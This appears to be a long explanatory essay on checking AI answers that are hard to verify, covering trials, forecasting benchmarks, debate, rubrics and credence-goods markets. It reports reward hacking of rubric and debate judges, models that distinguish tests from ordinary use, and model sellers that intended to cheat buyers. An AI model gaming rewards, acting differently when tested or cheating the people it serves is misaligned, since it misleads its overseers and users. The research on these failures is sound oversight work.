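The model's ideas scored 1.17 points higher than the human ideas for expected effectiveness in the first review, but 0.66 points lower for effectiveness in the second. Harsher reviewing can't explain the reversal, because the human ideas went through the same second review and kept almost the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness. Both groups lost points overall, but the model's ideas lost about three times as many.

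The study is too small to establish that the human ideas turned out better. They finished 0.66 points ahead, but with 19 ideas on one side and 24 on the other, that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The model's ideas fell by 1.88 points and the human ideas by 0.05, and this 1.83-point difference is much harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.003). It is almost three times as large as the final gap because it includes both the lead the model's ideas lost and the deficit they ended with.

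Si and colleagues also credit their study's design, which compares each idea with itself and so removes differences in quality between ideas. But this makes the result more precise only if ideas that score well at first also tend to score well later, and the two sets of scores were mostly weakly related. The fall in scores probably stands out mainly because it is so large.

Comparing the scores by idea is safer than counting each of the 181 reviews separately, which puts the human ideas significantly ahead on everything except novelty. Four or five people reviewed each paper, and a disappointing experiment would have lowered all their scores at once, so their reviews are not independent evidence about the idea. The comparison by idea shows that the model's ideas lost their lead, but not whether they ended up worse.

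### What the reviewers had overlooked

The first reviewers could not have seen some of the problems from a description alone. They often assumed an idea would work when they scored it. One wrote that a model's proposal for reducing bias would deserve a place at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that the method might not work. Reviewers who could see results relied on them heavily. One gave a low score to a method for producing empathetic replies because it was not much better than a basic request for empathy.

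The second group of reviewers also noticed faults that a careful reader might have spotted in the plan. They complained that one project compared its method only with the simplest alternatives, that another didn't use the same measures as earlier work, and that a third needed too much computing. The first group had almost entirely overlooked such problems.

The model's ideas were also less realistic about cost. Several called for native speakers or other experts to rate large numbers of answers. One idea scored high on excitement largely because it included such a study, but the researcher who carried out the idea used an AI model as the judge instead. A later reviewer complained that without human ratings it was hard to know whether the answers had improved. Researchers made the same substitution in 6 of the model's 24 ideas and in none of the human ones. Leaving out those six doesn't change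 the main results.

The researchers who carried out the model's ideas also spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the other group. This could have hurt the results, but reviewers gave the two groups the same average score for code quality and almost the same score for how faithfully they followed the idea.

This is some of the most direct evidence for the illusion hypothesis. The first reviewers were specialists who didn't know which ideas came from a model, yet they overrated the model's ideas more than the human ones. The second scores are also opinions, but they came from reviewers who had seen the results.

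The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now several generations old, and a current model might produce ideas that survive testing better. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, offer more recent evidence that ideas are hard to judge from their text. They paired 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of the same ideas. A judge reading only the text rated the rewrite higher in ten of the pairs, and letting the judge look up other work didn't prevent this. Nobody carried out the rewrites, so this experiment doesn't repeat the earlier one, and some of the ten may really have been better.

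### Developers who felt faster

A programmer can check a model's code by running it, but it's harder for her to tell whether the model saved her time. She does each task only once, with or without the model, so she has to estimate how long the other way would have taken.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, made the missing comparison with a randomised trial. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each.

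Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24 per cent. Afterwards they thought it had cut the time by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. On these averages, a task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 minutes with it, and the developer would have estimated 80. Economists had predicted a saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent, so both groups were further off than the developers.

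The developers had timed the tasks themselves, so they had the information. But each had only about 15 tasks of varying difficulty, which would make a difference of this size hard to see. They were also free to ignore the AI on tasks where it was allowed, and presumably would have done so more often if they had noticed it slowing them down.

The developers knew their projects very well, and the projects had high standards, which left less room for a model to help. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before the trial. Becker and colleagues say their result doesn't mean that AI is useless in other settings or that later models would slow down the same developers.

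Later models probably don't. METR, which ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026).

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, ten of the original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

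Both of the later ranges include no change, but METR thinks the figures understate the real benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people choosier.

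Timing became less reliable too, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR concludes that developers were likely faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much faster.

The claim that AI slows down experienced programmers is out of date, but programmers' own estimates of its effect may still be inaccurate. In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an attractive dashboard that their project hardly needs.

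METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed answered the survey, so the respondents may not be typical. No experiment measured how much AI had helped them.

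METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a newer pilot, gave all participants the same task and measured their results instead of relying on their impressions. They had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains a model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in the full eight. This is good evidence of progress between the two models, but it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

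### Code that passes its tests

When developers save time by writing code with a model, they can create more work for the people who review it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms, including code changes and work calendar entries. Coding productivity rose after firms adopted AI, but their software output didn't rise to match. Where firms used AI agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* also describes developers with AI writing much more code without a matching increase in the new software they release.

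Reviewers may be finding faults that automatic tests miss. For the patch study mentioned earlier, METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for their projects, but weren't told who or what had written them. The patches came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR counted any patch that hadn't passed the benchmark's tests as a failure.

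Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR scored the models relative to that figure, so a model scored 50 if the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of its patches. Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. Roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests would not have gone into the projects.

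Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the original problem. The main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that many patches went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality. Someone looking only at test results would have seen a larger improvement than the maintainers did.

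The comparison is partly unfair to the models, which had only one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise a patch after a reviewer objects. But it also favors the models in one way, since METR told the maintainers to ignore the requirement that a patch come with its own tests. Because the maintainers were inconsistent, a single rejection is weak evidence that a patch was bad.

Automatic tests can also reject a different solution that is just as good, because, as OpenAI points out, developers often write them for one specific change. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. The maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found a patch worth accepting for only one of them. Failing the tests was therefore much better evidence of a bad patch than passing them was of a good one.

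A maintainer's approval is a fuller check than a test, but it is still partly a prediction. Maintainers may not learn whether the code is easy to change, or whether it contains a security hole they missed, until long after they merge the patch. RLVR can reward a model millions of times for passing tests before anyone learns how well such code lasts.

### Forecasts

Forecasts become easy to check once the date has passed, but one result is seldom enough. A forecaster who gives an event a 70 per cent chance may have been sensible even if it doesn't happen, so researchers score many forecasts together. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't:

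Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent averages 0.25.

Early claims that models could match the best human forecasters were often based on questions that had already been settled. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, warns that a model may have learned the outcome in training or may find it in a misdated search result. In one such test, a model's Brier score of 0.0934 narrowly beat a human crowd's 0.0952. But the model's score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's, before a statistical correction that nobody had applied to the crowd. An informal attempt to reproduce the result on different questions failed.

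Metaculus avoids the problem by asking models and people about events that haven't happened yet. It pits a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen from the best on the site, against the ten best AI forecasting systems, or "bots", and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Questions in spring 2026 included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by the middle of March. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for each season in which the two teams met:

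| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead had almost vanished by summer 2026 and was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.94). This doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In spring, with 99 shared questions, Metaculus could only place the bots' true score between −4.9 and 2.4. The professionals had beaten the bots on 64 per cent of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

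The best individuals are still human. In Wilson's summer ranking of individual people and bots, four professionals finished ahead of every bot. But professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

A second benchmark, ForecastBench, gives similar results. It compares models with superforecasters, people who have an outstanding record of predicting events. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, and the institute expected models to catch up around November. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already too close to superforecasters to tell apart.

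This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare their old scores with models' scores on newer questions, and acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are competing against people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where people and bots forecast the same events in the same season.

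Some ForecastBench questions also come from prediction markets, and forecasters are given the current market price, which is a good estimate. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were given. None reliably beat it, including the superforecasters and the leading AI system. A forecaster could therefore score well on these questions by copying the price, without using any judgment.

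There is still strong evidence that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals, at least for events within a few months. But these systems do more than a chatbot does when a user asks it what will happen. Some run several searches, query more than one model and combine the answers. Metaculus's own simple bots gave a single model a standard prompt and a summary of the news, and none of them reached the top ten in spring 2026.

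### Which first impressions held up

A sceptical first impression can also go out of date. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he said that this had probably been true at the time but that AI forecasters were now close to top human performance. He works with a company that makes an AI forecaster, but he could point to a public leaderboard led by a bot. The tournaments don't record how convincing people found the forecasts before the results came in, so they can't show whether users would have trusted the forecasts too much or too little.

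Experts first expected human research ideas to get an average effectiveness score of 4.83, close to the 4.78 they later gave. They were much worse at predicting which individual ideas would do well, just as the German patients could not tell which of ChatGPT's answers to avoid.

Where first impressions failed, people or tests had checked only part of what mattered. Reviewers could see that an idea was original but not whether it worked. Developers knew how long a task had taken but not how long it would have taken without AI. Tests checked what a patch did in particular cases, not whether anyone would want to maintain it. In each case, the disappointing results turned up in the unchecked part, which took longer or cost more to examine.

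The studies used models of very different ages, so their results don't by themselves show that models are good at forecasting and bad at research ideas. The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the developers who slowed down in early 2025 were using that model or its successor. In the same months, the professionals on Metaculus were beating the bots by about 20 points. If researchers had tested forecasting only then, models would have seemed to fail at that too. Repeating the research-ideas experiment with a current model would help show whether the scores fell because of the kind of work or because the model was old, but it would take another hundred hours for every idea.

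## Can hard-to-check answers be made easier to check?

Few people can spend a hundred hours checking one answer. A faster approach is to mix questions with known answers in with the open ones and count the model's mistakes on those. Suppose the owner of a small firm wants to ask a model about employment law and has no lawyer to check the replies. She adds 60 questions that courts have already settled to her real ones, and the model gets all 60 right.

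The model may have been lucky. If it gets a share e of such questions wrong, the chance of 60 right answers in a row is (1 − e)⁶⁰. That chance drops to 5 per cent when e is about 4.9 per cent, so 4.9 per cent is the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate. For n probes without a mistake, a good approximation is

upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 / n

This gives a limit of 5 per cent for 60 probes without a mistake. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take 300 probes without a mistake, while one mistake among the 60 would raise the limit to nearly 8 per cent. Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and that reviewers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

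The rule also assumes that each question is a separate test. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports that people who test human experts rarely check this assumption, although one shared cause can affect many answers at once. Suppose the owner's 60 questions cover 12 topics, and the model gets all five questions on a topic right or all five wrong. She then has only 12 separate tests, so the upper limit is 22 per cent.

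### Do the probes resemble the real questions?

The limit applies only to questions like the probes, which is the method's weak point. The owner cares most about disputes that no court has settled, but she can use only settled ones as probes. Settled questions may be easier, and the model may have learned the published answers in training. If models are weaker where answers are hard to check, testing them only on checkable questions will miss that weakness.

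Researchers who consult human experts have worked on this problem since the 1980s. In a method called the classical model, experts answer the questions that matter along with some whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, they give a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. The organisers then give more weight to experts whose ranges fit the true values on the questions that can be checked. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 such studies and found that only 87 of the 322 experts passed the usual statistical test of whether their ranges were accurate.

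Colson and Cooke advise against testing experts with general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because the answers don't predict how well experts answer questions in their own field. Organisers look for unpublished figures from that field instead. For *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a study of which foods cause illness, the researchers wrote test questions about the sources of foodborne illness, including some about figures that did not yet exist. Someone testing a language model could similarly use figures published after its training.

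Even when probes closely match the main question, good answers to them don't guarantee a good answer to it. Colson and Cooke describe a study in which nine experts estimated the damage from invasive species that ships had carried into North America's Great Lakes. The test questions covered things like fish catches in 2006, which government reports later supplied. The main questions included what the catches would have been if the ships had never come. Only two experts did well enough on the test to count in the combined estimate. Their test results are a good reason to listen to them, but nobody can check their estimates of what would have happened without the ships. A model could likewise answer 60 questions about the psychology of apologies correctly and still give the user bad advice about her sister.

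A model may also behave differently when it is taking a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined distinguished internally between evaluation and ordinary use. *Blind testing in firearms* cites evidence that crime laboratory examiners, too, may behave differently when they know a case is a test, which is a reason to hide tests among real cases. The owner should therefore word her probes like her other questions.

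Researchers can also use known answers to test the people who check them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave people claims that a model had supposedly extracted from science articles, and made about 30 per cent of the claims false. People who saw the three most relevant passages judged the claims about as well as people who had the whole article, and did so faster. Those who saw a model's explanation caught fewer of the false claims. The researchers had told that model to justify each answer, so explanations from a model with neutral instructions might do less harm.

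A test like this can supply the detection rate missing from the user's tally. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her detection rate is about 60 per cent. If she then finds fault with 3 per cent of the model's real answers, about 5 per cent of those answers are probably wrong. But this assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones and that she raises no false alarms.

When there are no known answers to check against, a user can still find out what the advice depends on. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes checking whether a recommendation stays the same when someone fills in or extends the situation in reasonable ways. If the model recommends a letter but switches to a phone call once the user mentions that her sister is ill, the user learns that the recommendation depends on that detail. A recommendation that stays the same isn't necessarily right,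 because the model could be giving the same bad advice each time.

### Critique and debate

People can often recognise a flaw they would not have found alone. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using this ability to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and the proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Their first experiment was the handwritten-digit game that the 12 OpenAI models later had to reproduce.

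Later researchers tested debate on reading questions from QuALITY, the set Wen and colleagues used to study misleading answers. In 2022, short debates didn't make judges more accurate. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges who couldn't see the passage. The same year, a study led by Zachary Kenton found smaller and less consistent benefits when judges had the same information as the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) concludes that some earlier gains probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked, rather than from better checking. A debate about the letter couldn't benefit in this way, because neither model could quote the sister.

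The newest experiment with people gives debate some support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single model argued for one answer, sometimes the wrong one, accuracy went from 51 to 49 per cent.

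The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because each question had two possible answers. A judge who abandoned a false belief and guessed would be right half the time, and a group of about 90 guessers, roughly the number of judges here, would reach 57.6 per cent about one time in ten. Pooling several people's votes and giving confident votes more weight raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

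The same debates helped some AI judges and misled others:

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were too large to explain by chance. These models also started with far fewer mistakes to correct than people did, so the contrast with people is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers instructed the models to hold a true belief in half the cases and a false one in the other half, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent, about as high as people reached, but did not improve Claude Sonnet 4's.

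Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler setup, and their results may explain such differences. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a second model (the critic) said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged the answer. In three of five sets of models, the critic raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points. These judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. In the other two sets, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it.

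A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. This suggests that having another model critique an answer, then checking the critique, is a useful precaution that takes little effort. It may be better to get the second model's own answer before showing it the first. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a study of firearms examiners in which the odds of a second examiner disagreeing with the first were five times higher when the second didn't know the first one's conclusion.

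If a critic claims that an example breaks a program, a judge can run the example. If a critic objects that a user's letter to her sister will seem cold, the user can reread the letter, but she can't check how her sister will react. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to fields where objections are this hard to check.

### Can persuasion win the debate?

Debate can also provide the score for training a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems using verdicts from a weaker model, the judge, instead of an answer key. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6 per cent without a critic, 74.7 per cent with one and 77.3 per cent with the answer key, so the critic closed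 about 45 per cent of a small gap. Preventing the later decline matters more, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

This worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think a critic probably learns to fool the judge by default, and they acknowledge that the limit can also cut off useful explanations.

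Human judges have similar weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to its opening points. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the real culprit or an innocent suspect. The experiment was too small to show which tactics worked. The researchers also kept only debates in which the tactics swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, although training would also select for successful tactics.

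In all these experiments, researchers knew the right answer, so they could tell when the judge had chosen wrongly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) describes debates on subjective questions, for which nobody can calculate a judge's accuracy. Two models could debate whether the user should write or phone, and she might find the arguments useful, but the winner's advice wouldn't necessarily be better.

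### Rubrics

Experts can break "a good answer" into a *rubric*, a checklist of smaller questions that are easier to judge. A rubric for the letter might give points for apologising early, mentioning something the sisters enjoy together and leaving the question of their mother for later. A person or a model marks each item, and the score is usually the share of available points the answer earns. OpenAI's HealthBench scores answers this way, using doctors' rubrics for 5,000 medical conversations, as Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

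Rubrics are useful for testing because anyone can see why an answer lost points. Developers also use them as training rewards when no program can score the answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a project that used program-scored rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

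But a model can learn to satisfy the rubric's items without giving a better answer. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical and science questions, using another model to mark its answers against a rubric. A weak marker gave credit for many items that three stronger models all marked as failed. On medical questions, this undeserved credit grew from 39 to 65 per cent of newly earned credit during training. One common error was giving full credit when an item required two things and the answer contained only one.

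A stronger marker reduced this problem but exposed another. Judges with the medical rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions, but without the rubric, judges from the same three models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90 per cent of the rubric points were for including something, and about 9 per cent depended on being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong.

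*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of the damage to scoring answers by adding up rubric points. The researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of criteria from HealthBench. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on detailed rubrics like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that doctors had written to judge whether an answer makes the right decision for the patient. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long answer.

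The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see what the rubric rewarded. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Similarly, a letter to the sister could score 90 per cent by meeting nine easy items, even if it repeated the accusation about their mother, which the tenth item prohibited.

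They then grouped related items and gave an answer points for a group only if it met every item. They also added conditions, such as delaying urgent care, that cancelled a group's points. The score on the doctors' separate criteria recovered to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. On the fever question, the new model's reply was half as long and met both criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also finds that models exploit rubrics late in training, and proposes changing the reward during training so that a fixed template stops working.

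Rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, judges that saw no rubric nearly always preferred the trained model's creative and practical writing to the untrained model's. But those judges were AI models, as were the judges of the medical answers, and preferring a polished letter wouldn't show that it will end a quarrel. A rubric can also be no better than its writers' idea of good advice, even if a model follows every item.

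### Outcome records

A record of outcomes can test that idea. Besides recommending a letter, the model could give a 70 per cent chance that the sister will reply within three weeks of receiving it. The user can write down the forecast, score it when the three weeks are up, and check the model's calibration after many such forecasts. The best AI systems already forecast public events about as well as professionals do, though that doesn't show how well they can forecast what one user's sister will do.

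Forecasts about a private quarrel easily avoid the problem of leaked outcomes. Such leaks undermined some early forecasting tests, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, still lists them among the field's problems. The greater difficulty is collecting enough forecasts. If the user records 20 forecasts of 70 per cent, the margin of error is about 20 points either way, so she could hardly tell a well-calibrated model from one whose forecasts come true half the time. Records build up much faster when a computer can produce the outcomes. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) compares five models' predictions with measured results for 288 machine-learning ideas.

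A model can also give bad advice and still forecast its result accurately. A model that advised the user to do nothing, and gave a 95 per cent chance that her sister would stay silent, might score very well. Rewarding models for such forecasts could encourage them to recommend whatever has the most predictable result. The forecast for the letter covers only what happens if she sends it. To learn whether sending a letter is better than phoning, researchers would have to assign many people to one or the other at random.

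Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned participants in their well-being trial and kept about 95 per cent of them for the two or three weeks it lasted. Longer studies often lose far more people. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 439 of the 1,182 surveyed users of the chatbot service Character.AI (37.1 per cent) answered again about a year later. The researchers corrected statistically for dropouts, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the people who left.

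Suppose that 80 per cent of those who return say a model's advice helped. Without information about the others, the true share could be from 76 to 81 per cent if 95 per cent of people return, but from 30 to 93 per cent if only 37.1 per cent do. People who broke off contact with their families after following bad advice might be especially unwilling to answer.

Researchers can lose fewer participants by following up sooner, but early results may not predict later ones well. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) notes that estimating long-term outcomes from short-term ones is already difficult in experiments with people. For example, a letter might get a polite reply within three weeks, but the sisters might be no closer after three years.

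### Which obstacles remain?

The methods help with different reasons why an answer is hard to check:

| Method | Late outcome | Unseen alternative | Rare expertise | Expert disagreement | No fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer probes | Give an early estimate, if they resemble the real questions | No help | Experts can prepare the answers once | Need answers that experts accept | No help |
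| Critique and debate | Can expose some flaws early | No help | Help if the judge can check the objections | Show the reasons on each side | Can only compare arguments |
| Rubrics | Replace the outcome with expert opinion | No help | Experts can write the items once | Reflect the views of whoever wrote them | Score only the standards people chose |
| Outcome records | Still require waiting | Show average effects if people are assigned at random | Often need no expert to read the result | Can settle disputes about what will happen | No help |

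None of these methods can show what would have happened if a particular person had acted differently, or supply a right answer where none exists. Even a large trial comparing letters with phone calls couldn't show the user which would have worked with her sister, or whether she owed an apology.

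## When is it reasonable to trust an answer nobody can check?

People relied on answers they couldn't check long before language models existed. A driver takes a car with a strange noise to a mechanic, who replaces the gearbox. The noise stops, but the driver can't tell whether a cheap adjustment would have stopped it too. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the idea of *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer has to take on trust even after paying.

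Most goods are easier to judge. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give the examples of clothes, which buyers can inspect in the shop, and wine, which they can judge once they drink it. Users can likewise judge a sorting function once they run it. Chiu and Karni (2020) explain in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* that the buyer of a credence good can usually tell that a service was sufficient but not that it was necessary. The letter to the sister is even harder to judge, because the user can't tell whether it had any effect.

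Sellers seem to exploit this ignorance. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study of seven major operations, which found that the average person was a third more likely to have one than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Better health in doctors' families could explain some of that gap. Chiu and Karni also cite an experiment in Athens in which taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the best route.

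Some remedies work even if the buyer never learns to judge the service. Some countries bar doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe, which removes the profit from prescribing unnecessary ones. A warranty makes the mechanic pay if the repair fails. But a warranty wouldn't work for the letter, because nobody could establish that it had failed.

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, put language models into a market of this kind. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem and gained 10 points if the seller solved it. An expensive treatment cost the seller 6 points and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 points and solved only the small problem. Honest treatment would cost 4 points on average, creating 6 points of value per sale. If sellers always gave the cheap treatment, half the problems would remain and each sale would create only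 3 points.

When models played both buyers and sellers, and sellers weren't liable for unsolved problems, no transaction succeeded. The sellers set high prices and intended to cheat, and the buyers stayed away. Human buyers were also less willing to approach a model seller than a human one. Trade went much better when human sellers could choose a goal for the model acting for them and buyers could see the choice. Sellers whose models aimed to benefit both sides then got most of the customers.

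The experiment shows how much a buyer gains from knowing the seller's aims. It doesn't show that a chatbot giving family advice would cheat, because the chatbot has no expensive treatment to sell. Users can read developers' accounts of how their models should behave, but training can leave a model with other habits, such as flattery.

### Five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records. Someone deciding whether to believe a language model can use all five, but most are weaker evidence in that case.

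A layperson often can't judge an expert's *arguments* directly, because judging many of the premises also takes expertise. Goldman thinks a debate can still provide indirect evidence. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more, even if the listener can't assess the answers. Goldman is more doubtful about quick, smooth replies, since a good debater or a well-coached witness can produce those without knowing more. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay a lot for it.

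Training on human approval tends to reward a model for its manner. A model can also produce a smooth reply to any objection in seconds, whether or not the objection is sound. Having an answer to everything is therefore much weaker evidence of knowledge in a model than in a human expert, who has usually spent years on the subject. A model's arguments are most useful when they contain something the user can check.

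*Agreement* among experts counts as additional evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers add nothing to the guru's word, even though each is exactly as reliable as he is. A less obedient follower adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

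Suppose the user thinks there is an even chance that writing to her sister is better than phoning. An adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time tells her to write, which raises the chance to 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. When another adviser agrees, she should multiply those odds by

(agreement rate when the first adviser is right) / (agreement rate when the first adviser is wrong)

These are made-up rates for four possible second advisers:

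| Second adviser | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Chance that writing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and equally good | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| A similar model | 95% | 70% | 84% |
| A follower who always agrees | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| A follower who agrees six times in ten | 60% | 60% | 80% |

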